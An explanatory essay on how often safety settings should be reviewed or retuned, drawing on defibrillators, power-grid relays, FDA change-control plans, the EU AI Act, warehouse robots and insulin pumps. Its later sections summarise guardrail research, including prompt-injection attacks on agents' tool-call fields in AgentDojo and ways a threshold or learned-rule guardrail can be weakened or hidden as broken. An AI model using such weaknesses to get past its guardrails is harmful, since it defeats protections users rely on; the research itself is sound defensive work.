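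Working out what to change takes longer than making the change. An implantable defibrillator had over 100 settings by 2004, according to *A trial design for evaluation of empiric programming of implantable cardioverter defibrillators* (Morgan, Sterns and colleagues, 2004). The 2015 expert consensus statement contained 32 recommendations and needed an appendix that translated them for each manufacturer, according to *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement* (Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues, 2020). Varma and colleagues found the recommended settings more often at larger and teaching hospitals, which fits a shortage of expertise elsewhere.

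The odds of getting the trial's settings were about seven times as high for new devices as for old ones that a clinic reprogrammed. Doctors may put off the change partly because the patient feels the shock and they don't, but that is equally true with a new device. Something about the old devices made doctors leave these particular settings as they were.

Omission bias and status quo bias would produce this pattern. When a doctor implants a device, somebody has to choose a rate, but at a later check-up the doctor can leave it unchanged. New settings also carry a risk that is easy to blame on whoever chose them. Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes an editorial in which the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff recommended waiting for certainty before treating. Wilkoff warned that this would cause "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias", though it would still improve survival overall. If a patient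 dies of a rhythm that went undetected under the new setting, the record shows who raised the threshold, but nobody can identify the patients whom the change saved.

The same gap may have a more mundane explanation. Martini and colleagues mention that newer devices come with factory settings closer to those used in the trial. A doctor who always accepted whatever settings a device already had would give new patients the newer settings and leave existing patients on the older ones, without fearing blame or even thinking about it. The figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

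Nobody asked the doctors for their reasons either. Martini and colleagues suggest that some may not want to adjust a device until it has treated a patient needlessly, and that others had already adjusted theirs after such an event. Both explanations are guesses, and the second would be a legitimate reason.

Their own clinic, at a veterans' hospital in Wisconsin, shows that reluctance can disappear quickly. It wrote a standard set of values for each manufacturer, committed itself to using them, and within a year had reprogrammed the devices of all 193 eligible patients. None of them had inappropriate therapy, compared with six of 254 earlier patients, and the death rates were similar (4.1% and 3.5%). The study was small, and the earlier patients were not a randomised comparison group. Still, the difference between 2% nationally and 100% at one clinic suggests that individual doctors had been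 facing a decision that the clinic could make once for everybody. A shared protocol spreads the blame, supplies the expertise and makes reprogramming the norm, so the clinic's success doesn't show which problem had been holding doctors back.

### What practitioners told NIST

Newer AI systems have no such database of settings, and the closest evidence is what practitioners say. The NIST report is about monitoring, which an operator has to do before it knows that a setting needs retuning. The report draws on a review of 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025, attended by staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 people from companies and universities. Rao and colleagues sorted the comments and excerpts into themes.

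| Barrier | What participants or papers reported |
|---|---|
| Money | Monitoring costs a lot, especially for long tasks by AI agents or when a person must check the results |
| Expertise | Qualified staff are hard to find, and organisations without them may be overconfident |
| Incentives | Customers may not pay for monitoring, and competitors reward speed |
| Administration | Approval for a field study can take months, even if it is exempt from the rules on human subjects |
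| Pace | Vendors release new features faster than operators can check them |
| Baselines | Operators need agreed limits that show when a change in performance calls for action |

Several of these are ordinary costs, which would lengthen the best interval even for an operator that bore every loss itself. The row on incentives fits the split-cost explanation better. One participant said that vendors have no reason to build monitoring unless customers will pay extra for it. If those customers bear only a fraction of the harm, they have little reason to pay, so nobody buys the monitoring. The pressure to release quickly resembles the capability trap, since checking last month's model takes time away from work on the next one.

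Expertise adds to the cost of the work, but a participant warned that organisations without enough experts can develop blind spots. Such an operator may be unaware that the work is needed, rather than putting it off.

The report doesn't rank the barriers or measure how much delay each one causes. Although its quotations are anonymous, it relies on what people were willing to say in a workshop. An engineer can more comfortably complain about budgets in front of colleagues than admit to leaving a threshold unchanged for fear of blame. The prominence of money and staffing is therefore weak evidence against the psychological explanations. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, lists how often to monitor as an open question, so an operator who wants to do the work on time has no agreed schedule to follow.

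### The case for leaving a setting alone

It is sometimes sensible to put off a change, because the change can introduce a new error, as the edit to the Boston hospital's lead-test reminder did. A new value can be wrong in ways that years of use have ruled out for the old one. In some industries, a change also needs fresh approval.

Changing a setting too readily can make a stable system less stable. Suppose a guardrail raises 1,000 false alarms on an average day, with a standard deviation of about 32. Each evening, an operator moves the threshold just enough to cancel that day's difference from 1,000. After a day with 1,030 alarms, the operator sets the threshold to produce 30 fewer a day, although the extra 30 were due to chance. The next day's count then contains that correction as well as its own chance variation, so the standard deviation rises by 41% (a factor of √2), to about 45.

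A stable threshold also makes other problems easier to see. Each change shifts the normal range on a control chart of daily flags, so staff have to collect new counts before the chart is useful again. In the meantime, they could mistake a real fault for an effect of the retuning. Users learn what an alarm means at one threshold and may misread it when the threshold moves. An auditor can test one value thoroughly in a year but would struggle to test twelve that well, and after an accident, investigators would first have to establish which of the twelve had applied.

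These are reasons to make fewer changes and test each one well, but they are much weaker reasons to skip checking. Rescoring stored prompts doesn't change the threshold, so it doesn't disturb users or auditors.

The reasons for delay also weaken as evidence builds up. A clinic that kept its old defibrillator settings in December 2012 was waiting for confirmation of a single trial, whose findings on deaths even cardiologists called preliminary. A clinic that kept them for every patient in 2016 needed a better reason. Some doctors surely had one for particular patients, such as a history of slow but dangerous arrhythmias. But the records that Varma and colleagues used don't distinguish doctors who considered the new settings and rejected them for a patient from those who never considered them.

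## Review by schedule, by trigger and by law

Operators can follow the Wisconsin defibrillator clinic's example and decide in advance when somebody will review each setting, so that nobody has to argue for a review during a busy week.

Such a review needs an owner, a record of the assumptions behind the setting, a date or event that starts it, and a safe value to fall back on. The owner should be a job title rather than a named person, because people leave. A reviewer who finds a setting wrong may need weeks to choose a new value, and without a fallback the operator has to keep using the wrong value until then or stop the system.

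### An assumption record for a warehouse robot

This invented record is for a robot that carries goods through aisles where people also walk:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Setting | Top speed in aisles shared with people |
| Value | 1.0 m/s, in force since 3 March 2026 |
| Owner | Warehouse safety manager |
| Reason | The robot has to stop before it touches a person who is walking towards it |
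| Data used | 60 braking tests with a 200 kg load on a dry floor (slowest braking rate 1.5 m/s²); 400 scanner tests with staff in work clothes (shortest detection distance 2.5 m) |
| Assumptions | Braking rate of at least 1.5 m/s²; detection at 2.5 m or more; reaction time of at most 0.3 s; people walk at up to 1.6 m/s; only trained staff enter the aisles |
| Triggers | A hard stop below 1.4 m/s²; a detection distance under 2.5 m in the weekly test; new scanner, tyres, floor or software; a load over 200 kg; visitors in the aisles; any contact with a person |
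| Expiry date | 3 March 2027 |
| Fallback | 0.5 m/s until the owner approves a new value; a full stop if the scanner fails |

The value comes from a short calculation. If v is the robot's speed and a its braking rate, the distance it needs is:

distance = 1.6 × (0.3 + v/a) + 0.3 × v + v² / (2a)

The first term is how far the person walks before the robot stops. The other two are how far the robot travels while it reacts and while it brakes. At 1.0 m/s the total is 2.18 m. The engineers added a margin of 0.3 m, which brings it to 2.48 m, just under the 2.5 m at which the scanner detects people.

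The braking trigger is 1.4 m/s² rather than 1.5 m/s² so that one slightly slow stop doesn't start a review. At 1.4 m/s² the robot needs 2.28 m, which leaves a margin of 22 cm, and the margin runs out at about 1.22 m/s². The fallback speed of 0.5 m/s leaves a larger margin, because the robot then needs only 1.86 m even if its brakes work half as well as in the tests.

Several of the triggers depend on people who may never have seen the record. A purchasing manager who orders heavier shelving units may not know that 200 kg is a limit, so the operator has to put the question on the purchasing form as well. Writing the record takes perhaps an hour or two while the test results are still at hand, compared with the 40 hours it took to reconstruct a lost reason in the earlier illustration.

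### Two kinds of review on the power grid

A rule for the North American power grid lets companies choose between review by calendar and review by trigger. It concerns protective relays, which measure the current in a line and open a circuit breaker when there is a short circuit, or fault. The relay nearest the fault should act first, while those farther away wait in case it fails. If a distant relay acts first, it cuts off more of the grid than necessary.

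Engineers choose current thresholds and delays so that relays act in the right order. Many of these settings depend on the fault current, the current that flows during a fault. New power stations and lines change this current. Some relays act faster as the current rises, and two relays can speed up by different amounts, so they can act in the wrong order even though nobody has changed their settings.

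The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's mandatory standards. Under one of them, PRC-027-1, a company can study how its relays work together at least once every six calendar years. Or it can compare the fault current with a recorded baseline at least that often and do the study only if the current has changed by 15% or more. It can also combine the two methods. NERC's *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults* gives the example of a company that studies its equipment above 300 kilovolts on schedule and uses the comparison for the rest.

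In another of NERC's examples, the baseline current is 10,000 amps, and a check in March 2024 gives 11,250, a rise of 12.5%. The company needs no study, and the baseline stays at 10,000. When the current later reaches 11,500 amps, the rise is 15% and the company has to do the study. If it had moved the baseline to 11,250 after the first check, the second rise would have counted as only 2.2%, and a series of small changes could have continued indefinitely without a study.

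This trigger can take years to work, because the company has to make the comparison only once in six calendar years. In the example, the next one is due by the end of 2030, nearly seven years after the first. A new power station that raised the fault current by 30% in April 2024 might not trigger a study for most of that time. NERC responds that changes unconnected with building work on the grid are usually small and gradual. Companies also have to check new and revised relay settings before using them, in consultation with the owners of connected equipment.

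The comparison can also miss a setting that was wrong from the start, because it measures only change from the baseline. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, noticed this gap and proposed in 2017 that companies do an initial study. Most commenters objected to the cost. FERC's *Coordination of Protection Systems for Performance During Faults and Specific Training* (2018) reports that Hydro One expected about 30,000 hours of work. Tri-State estimated at least 20 hours at each of about 700 points on its network, or 14,000 hours in total, and thought the whole industry might spend more than $120 million. Entergy pointed out that poor coordination was involved in only 17 of 151 relay misoperations over four years.

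FERC dropped the proposal, partly because companies said they generally did such studies anyway. It also accepted the argument that some companies might have done valid studies without keeping the documents, and would have had to repeat the work just to prove it. An assumption record would have made repeating those studies unnecessary.

The six-year interval was a compromise too. El Paso Electric thought it too short, while ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that enforces NERC's standards, had suggested two years. The choice matters because, under the interval formula, reviewing a third as often or three times as often as is optimal costs an operator about 67% more than the minimum. The first six-year period ends on 31 December 2027 (ReliabilityFirst, 2021), so it is too early to judge the standard by a full round of reviews.

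### What each kind of review misses

For the warehouse robot, a yearly review in March and the triggers in the record would miss different changes:

| Change | Yearly review | Triggers |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner software in April | Finds it 11 months later | Start a review at once, if IT staff report the update |
| Brakes wear down slowly | Finds it at the next review | Start a review after the first hard stop below 1.4 m/s² |
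| Staff run in the aisles before Christmas | Probably misses it, because nobody runs in March | Miss it, because nobody measures how fast people move |
| The scanner tests left out people in dark clothing | Finds it if the reviewer designs new tests | Miss it, because the weekly test has the same gap |

Triggered reviews respond to a change faster than scheduled ones, but they only cover changes that somebody thought of. Scheduled reviews can catch the others, provided that the reviewer questions the assumptions instead of just renewing last year's approval.

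### Pinning a version

An operator can have fewer software changes to review by pinning a version, which means requesting a specific version of a vendor's model instead of the latest one. The model then stays the same until the operator decides to upgrade. If the vendor releases four versions a year and each would need the $8,000 retuning from the earlier example, an operator that upgrades once a year saves $24,000.

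However, a pinned detector may miss new attacks that a later version would catch. Pinning also prevents changes only to the component itself, so the threshold can still go out of date if the messages, the users or the purpose change.

A version pin lasts only until the vendor retires that version. The operator then has to retune on the vendor's timetable, and the new version may differ more from the old one than any single update would have. An operator that needs six weeks to collect, label and test new cases should write the retirement date in the assumption record and start the review at least six weeks before it. Staff can score the same new messages with both versions only while both are running, and without that comparison an unexplained jump in flags is harder to trace.

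### Permissions that expire

A permission with an expiry date ends unless somebody renews it, so access stops if nobody reviews it. Suppose the Claude Code user who allowed all Python programs in March had set that permission to expire after 90 days. It would have run out in June, around the time the user stored a database password on the same machine, and the user would have had to decide again. That timing is partly luck, because if the user had stored the password in April, the old permission would have stayed in force for another two months.

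Permissions that expire create work because staff have to renew them. An operator with 200 permissions that each last 90 days has to make about 811 renewals a year, or more than three every working day. At five minutes each, the renewals take about 68 hours a year. If staff overlook 3% of them, then about 24 times a year an agent loses a permission it still needs. People who face several renewal requests every day may also start approving them out of habit, as they do with an agent's commands.

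If only unused permissions expire, fewer renewals are needed. This removes access that nobody needs, but an outdated permission stays in force if an agent uses it every day.

Where a sudden stop is dangerous, the system should switch to a cautious fallback value when a setting expires. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit because someone missed a review date creates a new hazard, while one limited to 0.5 m/s is only slower. Some settings have no cautious value. An insulin pump, for example, should not stop or change its dose because a clinic appointment is late, and reminding the patient and the clinic would be safer.

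### When approval rules freeze a setting

Some operators and vendors need a regulator's permission before they can change a setting. In the US, a company that changes a medical device already on sale generally has to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. For AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, the median time from submission to clearance was 162 days (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*). A modest change to an existing device may take less time than a new product.

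Even without the wait, the cost of a submission is a reason to retune less often. If a submission added $42,000 (an invented figure) to the $8,000 cost of retuning, the best interval between retunings would rise from 5.7 to 14.1 months. The rule has a good purpose, because a new threshold can miss more disease than the old one, but it can also leave patients with a threshold that the maker already knows is out of date.

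#### Approving changes in advance

The US remedy is the predetermined change control plan. In its original application, a maker describes the changes it expects to make to the device, and the FDA reviews this plan along with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new submission for each one. Congress authorised such plans in 2022. The FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in 2023 and final guidance in December 2024. In August 2024 it published a draft that extends such plans to devices without AI, as King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* explains.

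The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. For an invented device that flags possible tumours on chest scans, the plan for its threshold might be:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
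|---|---|
| Planned change | The threshold may move anywhere between 0.40 and 0.60 |
| Method | Test each new value on at least 2,000 recent scans from five hospitals; use it only if it catches at least 90% of tumours and flags at most 15% of healthy patients |
| Likely effects | A lower threshold leads to more needless follow-up scans and a higher one to more missed tumours; the two test limits cap both |

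The maker could move the threshold to 0.55 after passing the tests. A move to 0.65 would fall outside the plan and might need a new submission. Real plans cover more than thresholds. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, an FDA official mentioned plans that let a maker add a compatible device or test for another human genetic variant.

Few makers have used the option. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had a plan. Almarie and colleagues found a higher share in 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two counts are hard to reconcile, because together they leave at most 15 plans for 2023 and 2025 combined. The researchers probably used different device lists or identified plans differently.

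By either count, most makers do not use a PCCP. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and write that the barriers have not been identified. Some makers may not expect to change anything that would need a submission. Others may find it hard to describe an update two years before they build it.

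Published information about the plans is also incomplete, as only 74% of plans reported how the maker would notify users of a change. A hospital that has set its own alarm on a device's score needs that notice, because even an update the plan allows can leave the alarm out of date.

#### One update made under a plan

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans to help diagnose a form of lung scarring, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Its maker used a plan to introduce a second version, which also takes account of a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

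| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Patients without it correctly cleared | 86.6% | 88.0% |

The two versions agreed on 96.7% of patients, and the improvements were small enough to be due to chance. The plan required only good evidence that neither rate had fallen by more than 10 percentage points. The new version also had to meet the targets set for the original device. Like the grid standard's fixed baseline, this requirement stops a series of slightly worse versions from each passing by comparison with the one before.

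The test used cases collected between 2005 and 2018, so like any replay of stored cases, it could not show whether the software suits today's patients. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker.

### The European Union's duties

The EU's AI Act also lets vendors get some changes approved in advance. A high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A change is exempt if the vendor defined and documented it during the original assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this description has to be. A vendor that describes the range of changes too vaguely could find that its change isn't covered.

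Two other articles cover the period between modifications. Article 9 requires risk management throughout a high-risk system's life, with regular and systematic review and updating. The vendor must identify and evaluate foreseeable risks, take measures against them, and consider new risks that appear in data from real use. Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse those data under a written monitoring plan, to check whether the system still complies with the Act.

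These duties don't apply yet because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The original Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to adopt a template for the monitoring plan. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this binding template with guidance, which would give vendors more freedom in designing their plans.

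All these rules leave much about individual settings unspecified. Articles 9 and 72 don't set a review interval, expiry date or fallback value for individual thresholds. The FDA's guidance describes what a maker may put in a plan, but makers don't have to have one, and the law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance isn't legally enforceable. The grid standard is the most specific, since it lists the types of relay function that companies must review, but it lets each company choose its own criteria for good coordination and requires no fallback.

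The medical and EU rules also place most of the work on vendors. If an operator picks its own cut-off for a vendor's score, that cut-off can therefore be out of date even when the product is fully compliant.

### Safety cases and certificates that change during operation

Engineers have proposed going further and keeping the whole argument for a system's safety up to date while it runs. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) cites UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that uses a detailed and evolving set of safety cases. The report describes continual adaptation as essential for machines that encounter new things. For example, if a self-driving car encounters a new kind of vehicle, its engineers need a way to collect data on it, retrain the car's perception and adjust how the car drives around it.

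In a report for the UK's defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer templates for such arguments, including one for changes to a system over time. They use the term "defeater" for a recorded reason why a claim might not hold. If the claim is that the warehouse robot always stops before it touches a person, a collision with somebody is a rebutting defeater, meaning a reason to think the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim that doesn't show it is false, such as somebody noticing that all the braking tests took place on a dry floor. The engineers then have to answer the doubt with new evidence or change the system. A list of defeaters can supply many of the triggers for an assumption record.

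Under a related proposal, dynamic certification, a regulator would approve a system for particular combinations of use and surroundings, and revise those approvals as evidence comes in. The robot might first get approval to carry boxes only in aisles restricted to trained staff. Approval for aisles with visitors would come later, after supervised trials, and the regulator could withdraw it. Supporters compare this with the way drugs move from small, closely watched trials to wider use.

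There is little evidence that any of this prevents accidents. Bloomfield and colleagues refined their templates in workshops with experts, which can reveal gaps in an argument but not how well it holds up in service. Supporters of dynamic certification illustrate it with a simplified model of a drone and a delivery robot, and Denney and Pai used made-up numbers in their example of a taxiing aircraft. Nobody appears to have compared the accident rates of operators that update their safety cases with those of operators that write them once. The comparison would be difficult, because an operator that keeps its safety case current is probably careful in other ways too.

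## Settings that adjust themselves

Between reviews, a program can adjust a setting slightly after every case, so nobody has to notice that the setting is out of date or find time to retune it.

### A threshold that responds to its own false alarms

The simplest self-adjusting threshold needs a target false-positive rate, a, and a step size, g. After each case that staff know to be harmless, the program does one of two things:

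- If the guardrail flagged the case, the program raises the threshold by g × (1 − a).
- If the guardrail let the case through, the program lowers the threshold by g × a.

With a = 0.01 and g = 0.1, each flag raises the threshold by 0.099 and each unflagged case lowers it by 0.001. One flag therefore offsets 99 unflagged cases, so the threshold stays level when the guardrail flags one harmless case in 100. If it flags three in 100, the threshold rises by 3 × 0.099 − 97 × 0.001 = 0.2, which makes flags rarer. If it flags none in 100, the threshold falls by 0.1 and flags become more common.

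In the earlier bell-curve example, an update added 0.5 to every score and raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 3.4%. A fixed threshold would leave the rate at 3.4%. With this rule, the threshold rises from 2.326 towards 2.826, and the rate falls back to about 1.3% after roughly 450 harmless cases.

A smaller step makes the threshold steadier but slower to adjust. With g = 0.01, the same recovery takes about 4,500 cases. Once the threshold has settled, the false-positive rate typically varies by chance between about 0.9% and 1.1%, compared with 0.7% and 1.4% for g = 0.1. A step size of 1 is far too large for this guardrail. Before the update, a single false alarm would raise the threshold from 2.326 to 3.316 and cut the catch rate from 75% to 38%. It would then take 99 unflagged cases for the threshold to come back down.

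Adding up all the steps shows why the rate settles near the target. If the guardrail flags F of N harmless cases, the threshold has moved by g × (F − aN) in total. Rearranged:

F/N = a + (total movement of the threshold) / (g × N)

If the threshold has risen by 0.5 after 10,000 cases, the average false-positive rate over those cases is 1% + 0.5/1,000, or 1.05%. The threshold can't rise forever, because once it is above every score, the guardrail flags nothing and the threshold falls again. The second term therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of cases grows.

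### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee for methods of this kind goes back to *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021), which is about prediction ranges, such as a range for a stock's volatility that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The method widens later ranges when the true value falls outside the range, and narrows them slightly when it falls inside. For a guardrail, a harmless message that scores above the threshold is equivalent to a true value outside the range.

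Their method doesn't move the threshold directly. It keeps a store of past scores and moves a level, αₜ, which is the share of stored scores that should lie above the threshold:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ)

Here α is the target rate, γ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. Gibbs and Candès proved that after N cases the average miss rate differs from the target by at most:

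(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ × N)

The proof makes no assumption about how the data change, but the bound is loose at first. With a target and starting level of 1% and the paper's step size of 0.005, the bound is 199/N after N harmless cases, so it takes nearly 40,000 of them to guarantee an average between 0.5% and 1.5%.

In practice the method can do better than the bound. Gibbs and Candès tested it on 12 stocks and on vote totals in about 3,000 US counties in the 2020 presidential election, which they ordered by time zone. The adaptive ranges stayed close to the 90% target throughout. Fixed ranges fell well below it whenever the count moved to a new time zone, and for Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis. (They displayed the four stocks on which the fixed method had failed most clearly, but report that the adaptive one did well on all 12.)

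The guarantee covers only the long-run average. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as weaker than the guarantee conformal methods give when the data don't shift. If traffic was steady, a guardrail that flagged nothing for 90 days and then 10% of harmless messages for the next ten would still average 1%. The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful messages. A guardrail that scored messages at random would also settle at a false-positive rate of 1%, but would catch only 1% of attacks.

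Gibbs and Candès also assume that the true answer arrives after every case, and leave late answers as an open problem. This matters for guardrails, because staff may need weeks to find out that a message was part of a fraud.

Their version has another weakness when the target is as low as 1%. At a step size of 0.005, three false alarms in quick succession push the level below zero. The threshold then becomes infinite, and the guardrail flags nothing until about 97 more harmless cases have passed. The direct rule with steps of g × (1 − a) and g × a avoids this. It comes from *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023), which calls it quantile tracking, and it reaches its target in the long run if the scores are bounded.

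### Thresholds for an agent's tool calls

An agent acts by sending structured commands, called tool calls, to other programs. A call that sends an email has separate fields for the recipient and the body. Text from a web page may reasonably influence the body, but it should never decide the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well thresholds for such fields hold up when conditions change.

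The check scored each field by how much more it resembled the untrusted text than the user's request, and let it through if the score was at or below a threshold. A field counted as a violation if an attacker had changed it and the check let it through. Violations were limited to at most 2% of target fields, which specify where an action goes, such as a recipient or a bank account.

The researchers set thresholds on three of the four groups of tools in AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents, and then applied the frozen thresholds to the fourth group. With six language models, this made 24 conditions:

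| Frozen threshold | Conditions within the 2% budget | Highest violation rate | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each kind of field, corrected for sample size | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |
| Separate for each kind of field, uncorrected | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| One for all fields | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| One that limits the average over all fields | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |

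The correction adds one imaginary violation to the calibration sample, which makes the threshold stricter when the sample is small. The threshold based on an average did worst because target fields were only about 12% of all fields. If every violation falls in target fields, an average violation rate of 1% across all fields allows a rate of about 8% in the target fields.

Freezing a threshold is therefore not always a mistake, but the only approach that always stayed within the budget interfered with 42% of harmless fields, which few users would tolerate for long.

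Rahman and colleagues then made the scores noisier in nine stages, using four models. With the single frozen threshold, violations rose from 1.7% to 5.7% and met the budget at only one stage. Separate frozen thresholds kept violations between 0.5% and 1.0%, and separate thresholds recalibrated at every stage kept them between 0.1% and 0.5%. Most of the improvement came from giving each field its own threshold. Recalibration roughly halved the remaining violations at the noisiest stages.

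Recalibration didn't help in eight other changed conditions, where separate frozen thresholds met the budget every time and recalibrated ones met it in 97.5% of cases. The frozen thresholds had presumably been stricter than necessary, and recalibration removed that margin.

Recalibration can also hide a broken detector. When the attacker's exact wording no longer appeared in the text, the AUROC of one score fell from 0.76 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing. A frozen threshold then allowed violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibration brought the rate below 0.1%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of harmless fields. An operator who monitored only the violation rate would have thought the check was working very well.

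These results all come from recorded runs in which the researchers knew which fields an attacker had changed. A live service would have to find that out case by case under the new conditions. Attacks were also far more common than in ordinary use, affecting 85% to 94% of target fields. If only 1% of those fields were attacked, a check that stopped nothing would still meet a 2% budget. Rahman and colleagues point out that an operator can avoid this by setting the budget as a share of attacked fields, but that requires enough known attacks to measure the share.

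### Rules learned from users' corrections

Moving a threshold can't teach a guardrail that one company lets staff share client details with a particular supplier and another doesn't. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, describe a method that leaves the guardrail itself alone and gives it a growing set of written rules. Most of the team work at Google. The method runs in a daily cycle:

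1. The guardrail, a small language model, allows or refuses each request, and users report some of its mistakes.
2. At the end of the day, a larger model turns the new reports into at most three general rules, such as one that allows sharing public information. A program merges rules that say nearly the same thing.
3. Where similar cases have received opposite answers, the program writes narrower local rules that describe what separates them.
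4. For each new request, the program looks up the most relevant rules and adds them to the guardrail's instructions. If it finds none that qualify, the guardrail decides as it did originally.

A general rule qualifies only after enough reports have supported it. The program counts the reports that agree with the rule (s) and those that contradict it (c), and calculates a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right. This estimate is the 5% point of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, and it has to reach 0.55. With no contradictions, it simplifies to:

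cautious estimate = 0.05^(1/(s + 1))

This gives 0.22 after one report, 0.549 after four and 0.61 after five, so a rule needs five agreeing reports. With one contradiction it needs seven, and with five contradictions about 15.

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 requests a day, on two sets of privacy questions and one of harmful requests to agents. They measured macro-F1 on separate test cases. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall, averaged over the "allow" and "refuse" answers. In the noisy tests, they reversed 10% or 20% of the users' corrections:

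| Method | All corrections right | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed guardrail | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Looking up similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| General rules only, no evidence test | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

When all the corrections were right, the local rules accounted for most of the difference between LiSA and the simpler rule-based method. When 20% were wrong, the evidence test mattered more. Without it, LiSA's score dropped to 0.854. Judging each rule by its plain success rate gave 0.883, because a rule with one success in one trial then counts as perfect.

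The evidence test is less strict than it seems, though, because every report from that day that recommends the same answer counts as initial support for a new rule, whatever the report was about. Five unrelated complaints about refusals could therefore be enough to put a new permissive rule into use the next morning.

The simulated users were also unusually helpful, since they reported every mistake. Real users mostly notice when a guardrail blocks too much, so a guardrail that learned from their corrections would probably become too permissive.

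The tests measured how well LiSA learns local norms that stay fixed throughout. By the same formula, a rule with 20 supporting reports would stay in use after eight contradicting reports and be dropped after the ninth. If a company reversed its policy overnight, an operator would do better to delete the old rule than to wait for nine such reports.

### Insulin doses set by software

The best evidence about self-adjusting settings comes from trials in people with diabetes. Clinics usually review insulin settings only a few times a year, but software could review them whenever there are enough new glucose readings.

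Nimri and colleagues (2020) compared such software with physicians in several countries. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* summarises the trial, in which 108 pump users aged 10 to 21 had their doses adjusted for six months, half by each method. Time in the target glucose range was not inferior with the software, meaning that any disadvantage was smaller than a margin the researchers had set in advance. There were fewer severe adverse events in the software group. (Another review, *Utility and precision evidence of technology*, puts the number of participants at 122.)

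This trial is especially relevant because both groups used pumps and the main difference was who chose the settings. It shows that a program can do about as well as physicians over six months, though not that it can do better than a good one. That is valuable where there are too few physicians to review settings often. According to the pediatric review, the developers had not fully disclosed the algorithm, and the trial covered only one device setting.

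Newer trials give mixed results:

| Trial | Participants | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing advice for people on injections (Bisio and colleagues) | 80 | 3 months | No significant gain in time in range |
| Meal-dose calculator that learns, compared with one that doesn't (Unsworth and colleagues) | 33 analysed | 12 weeks with each | No significant difference in daytime time in range |
| Software compared with senior physicians, type 2 diabetes | 149 | Not comparable with the pump trials | Not inferior, no added risk of adverse events |

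The last row is from *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*. An adjustment may achieve nothing if people override it, as the calculator trial described in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* suggests. Participants accepted 78.7% of the learning calculator's suggested meal doses, compared with 93.5% of the ordinary calculator's, and when they changed a dose, they cut the learning calculator's by more.

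#### The iLet pump

The iLet insulin pump has no basal rate, carbohydrate ratio or correction factor for anyone to set. *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* explains that the user sets it up by entering only a body weight. The pump assumes a need of 0.6 units of insulin per kilogram a day, so a 70 kg person would start at 42 units a day. It then adapts using the user's glucose and its record of the insulin it has delivered. At meals, the user enters only whether the meal is usual, larger or smaller, and the pump learns a dose for each.

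A 13-week randomised trial compared the iLet with usual care in children and adults. According to *The Artificial Pancreas and Type 1 Diabetes*, the iLet lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over about three months, by 0.5 percentage points. Time in the target range rose by 11 percentage points, or more than two and a half hours a day. Time below the range, where too much insulin causes harm, did not differ between the groups.

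Usual care included pumps that already adjusted insulin automatically, but also simple pumps and injections, so some of the gain probably came from automatic delivery rather than from removing fixed settings. In an extension, 90 people from the usual-care group switched to the iLet for 13 weeks. According to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a congress report, their results improved without more low readings, and the pump's maker supplied the devices and part of the funding.

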